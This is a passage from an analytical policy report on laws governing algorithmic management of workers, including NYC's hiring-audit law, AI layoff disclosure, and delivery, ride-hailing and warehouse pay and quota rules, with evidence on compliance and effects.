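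Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, because software that chose people by lottery would score close to a perfect 1. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave them to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some past data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list further problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits include. They work for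 Eticas, an auditing firm that sells a compliance tool for this law, but their complaints are about the law's own tests.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rule defines this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

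The law applies if the electricity company hires phone workers by giving a software score 40% of the marks, an interview 30% and references 30%. If the company changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, though the software and most of the hiring decisions may be the same. A company that never writes down its weights can conclude that its recruiters decide. In the Washington hiring experiment, people mostly followed moderately biased advice, which suggests that software can dominate a decision that people formally make.

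An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it needs no one's approval and files nothing with the city. An applicant could therefore encounter the same software at two companies and find a published audit at only one.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, tested compliance with the law from the applicant's side. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

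These numbers look terrible, but they don't give a rate of law-breaking. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing posting:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and is keeping it private to reduce its legal risk.
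6. It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of the missing audits are breaches of the law and others are legal. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but can't confirm that it broke the law. If the law covered only 15 of the 267 employers, the 14 audits would mean almost full compliance. If it covered half of them, about one in ten complied.

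The employers' replies suggest that many posted no audit because the law did not cover them. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said it did not apply to them. They could all be right, but the law gives nobody outside the company a way to check. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The published ratios were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant or the federal government can use a posted ratio of 0.7 as evidence in court, and the law doesn't protect employers from this.

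A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows how strong that incentive could be. A company fined the maximum of $1,500 every day for a year would owe $547,500. At a 1% chance of that happening, the expected cost of hiding the audit would be about $5,500. One federal case over hiring software, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, ended in a $365,000 settlement. If posting a bad ratio raised the chance of a similar case by five percentage points, the expected cost of posting it would be about $18,000. Even a large fine deters few companies if the city hardly ever imposes it.

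The study is limited because it ran less than five months after enforcement began, when auditors were scarce, and mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates. Warehouses or call centres might behave differently. The students also didn't apply for the jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study contains one small piece of evidence on adoption, from an employer that said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Whether that was good for applicants depends on how biased its recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

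### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's Audit Report 2024-N-6 (December 2025) examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had no effective system for enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

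The 17 are potential breaches, and the department has not agreed to investigate them all. They concern the quality and data of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and how companies posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review covered companies that had tried to comply and missed employers that had posted nothing.

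The department relied mostly on complaints but received few. When state auditors tested 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. But fixing the helpline would help only a little, because rejected applicants who never received a notice usually do not know that software played a part.

*Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate without a complaint. The state's auditors, however, said that the law allows the department to look for breaches itself, but that the department rarely did so. The department also made little use of the expert help offered by the city's technology office.

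The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. That is a weak defence, since it had hardly looked for breaches. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, though these recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that post nothing.

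### What the city has changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and is a much more aggressive enforcer. But his early campaigns have been about hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), which doesn't mention Local Law 144 in its account of his priorities.

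The rule that lets employers decide whether the law covers them seems likely to stay. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules the department plans to write or change by June 2027, including rules on the wrongful deactivation of app drivers but none on hiring tools. The promised improvements to complaint handling don't need a new rule, so the agenda doesn't show whether the department has made them.

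The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect workers, but City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) limits the study to city employees. The city was still working out a broader strategy in October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

Illinois has required employers to tell workers about the use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, but as of June the state had postponed its detailed rules, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Until the state issues them, neither employers nor anyone checking their compliance can be sure what a proper notice contains.

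### Layoff notices that never mention AI

New York State's rule requires much less of employers. Companies planning a large layoff must already notify the state 90 days ahead. Since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and an employer who ticks it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none on 3 December, but it refers to "the year since" the change, so its count may also stop in the spring.

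Companies mention AI much more readily elsewhere. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Giella. That was 21% of all the cuts it recorded, and up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The two counts may rest on many of the same company statements, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

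It is hard to believe that none of the New York layoffs were related to automation. If only 2% of companies filing notices had such a layoff and admitted it, the chance of finding none among 160 would be about 4%.

Part of the gap comes from which layoffs the form covers. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* gives the main thresholds, which are at least 50 full-time staff and a layoff of either 250 people or at least 25 who make up a third of a site. If the electricity company replaced 60 of its 200 phone workers with a chatbot, it would not have to file a notice, but it would if it replaced 70. A company that stops hiring instead of laying people off never reaches the threshold. The national counts include companies of every kind across the country, and a few very large employers could account for much of the total.

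Employers also have several reasons not to tick the box:

- **Reputation.** The head of a company that sells layoff software told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).
- **Legal exposure.** Someone with authority to bind the employer has to sign the notice, as Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* points out. A careful lawyer would probably advise against volunteering a cause that a union could quote later.
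- **Vagueness.** A call centre may lose a client, cut 70 jobs and rely on a chatbot to cover the rest of the work. Its managers could sincerely say that the lost client was the cause.
- **Little chance of discovery.** Only the company knows why it chose those jobs, and an employer that overlooked the question looks the same as one that considered it and meant no.

*New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the form's question about AI-related layoffs as mandatory. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks employers still need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. Companies filling in the form could also interpret it differently, as these lawyers do.

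Companies have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors, because blaming AI for layoffs makes them sound modern, while blaming weak sales makes them sound as if they are in trouble. Some may also count jobs they cut to pay for AI spending, even though no software took over the work. The 208,000 could therefore be higher than the number of jobs AI has replaced, but it could also be lower, because it leaves out companies that say nothing. Few firms in the OECD's 2026 surveys said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, which is a reason to be cautious about the announcements.

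The state could cheaply check the answers on its form by comparing each notice with what the company told investors and the press that quarter. A company that credited AI in public but left the box blank would at least have to explain the discrepancy.

Other states are copying the idea. Connecticut added an AI question to layoff notices in October 2026, and California's SB 951 will require a similar disclosure but leave the penalties for breaking the layoff law unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). New York's legislature has also passed the bill that would make larger employers report AI's effects every year, and in August its sponsors were urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The bill would cover job losses too small to require a layoff notice,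 but the state would still have to rely on employers' own accounts of the cause.

### Drivers who went to court

Europe's GDPR gives individuals rights they can enforce themselves, and drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have used them. Drivers backed by a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European base. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases.

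In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this review was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. It ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them and Ola to disclose more about how its software profiled drivers and docked their pay. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not complied properly for two of the drivers and put the penalty at €584,000. The Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber €10 million in January 2024, partly because the company had made it needlessly hard for drivers to request their data.

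These cases show that a court can check an employer's claim that a person made the decision. Nobody checked this for the New York employers that considered themselves outside Local Law 144. But the drivers needed a union, lawyers and about two and a half years, and the ruling on the closed accounts was mainly about getting an explanation. A few cases against well-known apps also can't show how many ordinary employees use the same rights. The phone worker would have the right to ask for her data, but she probably wouldn't sue on her own.

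### Which rules employers follow

New York City's minimum pay rule for delivery workers is a useful comparison because the same department enforces it. In January 2026 the city announced a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms over alleged underpayment, and one company agreed to reinstate as many as 10,000 workers. The pay rule differs from the hiring-algorithm law in that the city could tell when companies appeared to break it.

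| Rule | Who decides whether it applies? | Who can spot a breach? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer, in practice | Rarely anyone outside the company | Up to $1,500 a day for each violation |
| New York's layoff question | The employer judges the cause | Rarely anyone outside the company | Unclear for a wrong answer |
| New York City delivery pay | The city, from pay records | Workers, and the city through monthly reports | Back pay, damages and penalties |
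| GDPR rights on automated decisions | A court, if someone sues | Workers who obtain their data | Court penalties and regulators' fines |

The test for which tools a law covers probably matters most. *Null Compliance* recommends basing it on a tool's purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks job seekers needs an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, but it would also require audits of some tools that hardly influence hiring. A public register of audits would help too, because inspectors could look for missing entries instead of searching thousands of websites.

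Inspectors also need regular data. Delivery platforms send the city monthly reports, but under the hiring law the city has to wait for complaints from people who don't know they have grounds for one. There are also far fewer delivery platforms than employers, and pay is easier to check than bias, so inspection alone would not make the hiring law work as well as the delivery pay law.

The size of the fine seems less important. Local Law 144 allows substantial penalties but had little visible effect. The question asking employers whether AI contributed to layoffs also failed, and no one tested the penalty for a false answer.

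A private right to sue helps most when workers can already see the harm. Adding one to a disclosure rule can backfire, because employers will hide audits that plaintiffs could use against them. Applicants can already sue under general discrimination law, and Goldfarb notes that courts are letting claims against software suppliers go ahead, as in a case against Workday. Connecticut's new law partly addresses employers' reluctance to audit. It says that using an automated tool is no defence to discrimination, but lets courts consider evidence that an employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers some reason to test, but still little reason to publish a bad result.

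California's SB 947, the law on dismissals, repeats one of New York City's mistakes and avoids another. Its main duties apply only if the employer relies "primarily" on the software, which sounds much like the test that 23 of 26 New York employers said didn't cover them. But an employer that used a system must prove that it didn't break the law. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The phone worker would at least know that she had lost her job, but she would still have to suspect the software and persuade the Labor Commissioner to ask about it.

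## Before-and-after studies of platform and warehouse laws

The closest evidence on whether such laws help workers, beyond whether employers comply, comes from delivery apps, ride-hailing and large warehouses, where software already assigns tasks and records how fast people do them. The laws there deal with pay, employment status and work speed, and most don't mention AI, but they cover people in much the same position as a phone worker whose calls a system assigns and scores. The evidence on pay is far better than the evidence on employment status or warehouse quotas.

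### Seattle's minimum pay per delivery

Since 13 January 2024, delivery apps in Seattle have had to pay drivers a minimum for each delivery. The 2024 rate was 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that was more, so a 20-minute, four-mile delivery paid at least $11.76. Tips don't count towards the minimum, and only the minutes between accepting an order and completing it are counted. The city set the per-minute rate above its ordinary minimum wage to make up for unpaid waiting, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026).

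In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied how the rule affected drivers' incomes in its first six months. They used records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings across platforms and that covers about a tenth of platform drivers in Washington State. To account for other changes in the same months, they compared changes in Seattle drivers' pay and workload with those of drivers elsewhere in the state, where no minimum applied. The two groups had followed parallel trends for the five months before the rule.

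The main results concern 377 Seattle drivers and 908 others who had been doing more than about 20 deliveries a month.

| Outcome for regular Seattle drivers | Before the rule | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, with bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −16 |
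| Deliveries per hour | 1.98 | −0.34 |
| Wait between deliveries (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 6.9 minutes | +5.4 minutes |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | +$28, indistinguishable from zero |

Earnings rose in the first month and then fell back. Drivers who kept delivering made about 26% fewer deliveries. They don't seem to have worked shorter hours, although the estimate is imprecise. They also drove about a quarter of a mile further between deliveries at their own expense, so the extra waiting gave them little rest.

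The estimate of no change in monthly earnings is also imprecise. The margin of error runs from a loss of about $80 a month to a gain of about $140, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. The drivers the study counts as Seattle drivers made about half of their deliveries in the surrounding county, where the rule didn't apply, which dilutes the estimates. Drivers who made fewer than 20 deliveries a month earned about $23 more, from a base of $63, but that could be chance.

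The city's data are much more favorable to the rule. They cover all 92,801 people who worked for the five largest apps from January 2024 to June 2025. After expenses, base pay averaged $30.12 per hour on a delivery and $15.98 per hour online. The city compares the $15.98 with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the rule. But its measure leaves out tips, which fell from as much as 48.8% of earnings before the rule to about 14% afterwards. An and colleagues also found that base pay rose by about $155 a month, but that lower tips offset $144 of the increase.

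### How a higher rate can leave earnings unchanged

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 drivers share 1,000 deliveries an hour and get $10 per delivery, including tips. Each driver makes two deliveries an hour and earns $20, about what she could earn elsewhere.

1. A new rule raises pay to $14 per delivery. The apps pass on some of the cost, and customers order less, so there are now 900 deliveries an hour.
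2. Total pay rises from $10,000 to $12,600 an hour. If the same 500 drivers shared it, each would earn $25.20.
3. Anyone can sign up, and $25.20 attracts people whose other jobs pay $20. Drivers keep joining until 630 of them share the $12,600, which gives each of them $20 again.

Each driver now makes about 1.4 deliveries an hour instead of two and spends the rest of her time looking for work. The 130 newcomers earn no more than they could have in other jobs. In this example, total pay would have shrunk only if orders had fallen by more than 29%.

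The real numbers fit this pattern. At $10.37 per delivery, 100 deliveries pay $1,037. At $13.93, about 74 deliveries pay the same, or 26% fewer. Within three months, newcomers were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, while in the rest of the state drivers who had been there before the rule made twice as many as newcomers. An and colleagues accept that a sharp enough fall in orders could also explain the result, but the influx of newcomers suggests that open sign-up played a large part. They also cite Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, who found that when Uber raised its rates per trip, more drivers joined and waited longer, until hourly earnings returned to their earlier level.

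If the electricity company replaced its phone workers with freelancers who logged in through an app, a legal minimum per call would have the same weakness. The company could sign up any number of them, since it would pay them nothing while they waited for calls.

### New York City pays for waiting time

New York City has enforced a minimum pay rule for restaurant deliveries since 4 December 2023. Restaurant Business reported that apps could pay either $17.95 for every hour a courier was logged on or $29.93 for every hour spent delivering. Khafagy's *NYC Delivery Workers Earned $104M Extra in Tips Under New City Law* reports that the hourly minimum had reached $22.13 by 2026. An app that pays by the logged-on hour loses money on idle couriers, so it has a strong reason to let fewer couriers log on.

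In response, the apps capped the number of couriers who could be active at once, and at one point Uber Eats had more than 27,000 people on its New York waitlist, according to Chamber of Progress' *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026). The table gives weekly averages from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Restaurant Delivery App Data*.

| Weekly average | October–December 2023 | October–December 2024 |
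|---|---|---|
| Hours spent waiting for orders | 1,017,000 | 186,000 |
| Hours spent delivering | 861,000 | 888,000 |
| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million |
| Workers making deliveries | 78,000 | 60,000 |
| Earnings per hour, with tips | $12.12 | $22.28 |
| Total earnings, with tips | $22.8 million | $23.9 million |

Earnings per hour rose by 84%, mostly because waiting time disappeared. Total earnings rose by only 5% and were shared among fewer workers. This comparison understates the gain because the rule already applied for about four weeks of the earlier quarter. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection compared spring 2023 with spring 2024, which avoids that overlap, and found that hourly earnings rose by 112%.

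The figures also overstate the change in one respect, because they count a courier who uses two apps as two workers. If a courier waits for an hour with two apps open, the data record two hours of waiting. If she closes one app, they record one hour, though she still waits just as long. Double counting therefore probably accounts for some of the 831,000 lost waiting hours and some of the 18,000 lost workers.

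This makes it hard to say how many people lost work. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose supporters include Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub and Instacart, puts the number at 28,000, roughly the drop from about 87,000 delivery workers in early 2022 to a low of about 59,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Its campaign website gives a figure of more than 42,000, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). James Parrott, an economist who commented on drafts of the city's original study, reports a fall from 76,000 just before the rule to 70,000 at the end of 2025 in the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*. Even the smallest of these estimates depends on how many couriers stopped using a second app, a problem the lobby group's paper acknowledges.

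Parrott argues that New York's rule worked better than Seattle's because it stopped the apps from signing up more people than they had work for. In the example above, each driver would have earned $25.20 if the app had kept all 500. If it had cut the number to 400, each would have earned $31.50, but 100 people would have lost the work. Couriers who can commit to regular hours are therefore most likely to gain, while people who delivered occasionally to top up another income lose out, as does anyone who arrives in the city after sign-ups have closed. Job guarantees for dockworkers and German works councils' protection of staff also left newcomers worse off.

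Customers paid more too. Average fees per delivery rose from $5.54 to $7.55 over the year. DoorDash said in 2024 that the laws in New York and Seattle had meant "fewer orders for merchants, and less work for Dashers" (Fortune, 2024). Orders did fall in Seattle at first, but in New York they rose from about 2.6 million a week to 3.3 million by mid-2025. With no comparison city, it is impossible to tell whether they would have risen faster without the rule.

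New York's rule seems to have led the apps to manage couriers more closely with software, since the apps now decide who may log on and when. Couriers made about 3.1 deliveries per delivering hour in both years, so they don't seem to have worked faster during trips. But they lost most of the gaps between trips, which may make the work feel more intense to those who used the gaps to rest. The city has since restricted the apps' power to close couriers' accounts, but Streetsblog NYC reports that the law doesn't cover temporary lockouts.

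### The tipping screen

The apps also responded by changing what customers saw. In Seattle, Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting people tip at checkout, and tips fell most on those two apps. DoorDash added a $4.99 fee and labelled it a response to regulation.

New York provides a cleaner test. In the week the pay rule took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to a screen that customers saw only after ordering. The average tip on the two apps dropped from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. The screen change was probably the main cause, because tips held steady on rival apps that had to follow the same pay rule but kept their screens unchanged. If customers had tipped less because they had heard that couriers were earning more, tips would likely have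 fallen on those apps too.

The city estimates that the resulting drop in tips cost workers $554 million up to mid-2025, offsetting almost half of the $1.2 billion in extra pay from the apps over the same period.

In January 2026 New York City began enforcing a law that makes delivery apps offer a tip before or during checkout, with an option of at least 10%. Uber Eats and DoorDash sued to stop it. Over the following four weeks the average tip rose from $1.18 to $2.29, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026). The city saw no effect on the number of orders. Tips are still below their old level, partly because the law doesn't require the apps to restore the tipping screens they use elsewhere, and the apps have sometimes set lower default tips in New York.

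It's unclear why the companies made the change. They may have wanted to soften the effect of higher fees on customers. An and colleagues suggest that some may also have wanted to turn drivers against the Seattle rule, in which case they might restore tipping once they accepted the rule as permanent. Either way, legislators who set a minimum for one part of workers' pay should expect companies to use their software to change the rest.

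### Ride-hailing and the price of a lockout

New York's older rule for ride-hailing has been in force since February 2019. It sets a minimum pay per trip that accounts for the time drivers spend without a passenger. The regulator measures the utilisation rate, which is the share of working time that drivers spend on trips. The lower the rate, the higher the minimum for each trip. For example, if drivers carry passengers 60% of the time, the minimum has to be $50 per hour with a passenger for them to earn $30 per working hour.

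*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) analysed 500 million trips and found that driver pay rose by about 9% in the first year. Fares rose only a little more than in Chicago, which had no such rule. New York's drivers did better than delivery workers under Seattle's rule. However, Parrott has been closely involved with New York's pay rules, and the study ends before the pandemic.

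The formula also gave the companies a way to cut pay by locking drivers out of the app. If a driver is out for ten hours, carries passengers for six and is locked out for two of the other four, the data show eight working hours and a utilisation rate of 75%. If this happened to drivers across the city and the regulator recalculated the minimum, the rate would fall from $50 to $40 per passenger hour, and his pay for the same day would fall from $300 to $240.

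Uber and Lyft locked drivers out of their apps in 2024. David Do, who then ran New York City's taxi regulator, testified that the main purpose was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate", according to citymeetings.nyc (2025). An Uber spokesperson said the pay formula had created perverse incentives, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The 2025 rules changed the calculation and require 72 hours' notice of a lockout. Uber said it expected no more lockouts, but it had already stopped taking on new drivers and kept a waitlist.

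Lockouts can also help the drivers who remain. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulated a ride-hailing market and found that lockouts raised driver income by 15% under a moderate minimum wage. The effect on drivers depends on whether the rule counts the hours when they are locked out but can't do anything else. Lawmakers would face the same choice in writing a rule for call-centre freelancers.

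### Spain's Rider Law

Spain's Rider Law, in force since August 2021, regulates employment status instead of pay. It presumes that a delivery courier is an employee if a platform manages the work through an algorithm. The EU's platform directive later took a similar approach for all platform work. Employees get the minimum wage, paid holidays and sick pay. Because employers must pay them for the shift, they are also paid for much of the waiting time that Seattle's rule leaves unpaid.

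Deliveroo left the country that November. Just Eat signed an agreement with the two largest union confederations in December 2021. Glovo, the biggest Spanish platform, changed its app to give couriers nominally more freedom and kept treating most of them as self-employed. The labour ministry fined it €79 million in September 2022 and more after that, but Glovo did not finish moving its couriers onto employment contracts until 2025. For about four years, the law's effect on couriers depended largely on which app they worked for. Just Eat couriers gained security, Deliveroo couriers lost their platform, and most Glovo couriers saw little change in status. All the companies that stayed still used software to assign orders, so the law changed the terms of the work more than the technology.

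To get a sound estimate of the effect on employment and pay, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. They could do this with Spain's social security records, which cover both employees and registered self-employed people. They could compare couriers with similar freelancers whom the law didn't cover, and use Glovo's late switch as a second test. They would have to allow for the recovery from the pandemic, which was changing demand for deliveries in the same months. They would also miss couriers who rented other people's accounts, and those couriers may have had the most to lose when platforms began checking contracts.

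The law also gave works councils at all companies, not only platforms, the right to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or jobs. It is one of the few general laws that would let a phone worker's representatives ask how the company's software scores calls. But self-employed couriers have no works council, so Glovo's refusal to employ its couriers also kept most of them from using the right. Employers also don't have to file what they disclose with any public body, so outsiders can't easily count how many comply. New York City's law on hiring software had the same problem. Just Eat's agreement set up a joint committee on the algorithm, which suggests that the duty to disclose is more useful where a union can negotiate as well as ask for information.

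### Warehouse quotas

Warehouse quota laws come closest to regulating the pace of work set by software, which is among the features of algorithmic management most strongly linked to strain. California's law, in force since January 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 people at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. They must give each worker a written description of any quota, including the penalty for missing it. They may not discipline a worker for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that prevents her from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. A worker who thinks a quota prevented any of these can ask for a copy of it and for 90 days of her own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above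 the average.

The best-known enforcement case is against Amazon. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited the company for 59,017 violations at two warehouses and fined it about $5.9 million, or $100 per violation. Amazon appealed. It said it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against their colleagues' performance over time, while the Commissioner held that the law was meant to cover exactly this kind of system. The dispute matters well beyond warehouses, because a law limited to fixed quotas would not cover systems that compare workers with each other. If the electricity company dismisses the slowest 5% of its phone workers every quarter, for example, nobody has a fixed target, but everyone has to keep up with a standard that rises as their colleagues speed up.

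The law probably has little direct effect on adoption, because employers can still track workers and buy faster systems. It should mainly benefit workers who were skipping breaks to keep up, while employers bear the cost of disclosure and any lost output. The citation shows that the state can find a breach in a large company's paperwork, but not that the work became slower or safer. There seems to be no good estimate of the law's effect on injuries.

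The data needed for a before-and-after study of warehouse quota laws exist. Large American warehouses report their injuries and hours worked each year to the federal safety regulator, which publishes the figures for individual sites. A study could compare California's warehouses with those in states that had no quota law, before and after 2022, and then do the same for states that later passed quota laws. It could also compare sites just above and below 100 workers, as long as it left out companies that the statewide threshold covers anyway.

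A before-and-after study of warehouse injuries would need many warehouses. Suppose a site has 500 full-time workers and 30 injuries a year, or six per 100 workers. Chance alone would typically change that number by five or six from one year to the next, so the effect of a law that prevented three injuries could not be detected at one site. Across 100 such sites, the law would prevent 300 of 3,000 injuries, well above the typical chance variation of about 55.

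Injuries might have fallen in 2022 and 2023 even without California's warehouse law, because online shopping surged during the pandemic and brought many inexperienced workers into warehouses shortly before the law took effect. Workers who feel safer from discipline may also report more of their injuries, which would make a successful law look like a failure. Researchers could partly address this by looking separately at broken bones and other injuries that are hard to hide. To learn whether the law slowed the work, they would also need quota and speed data. Employers hold those records, and the law requires employers to share them only when an individual worker asks.
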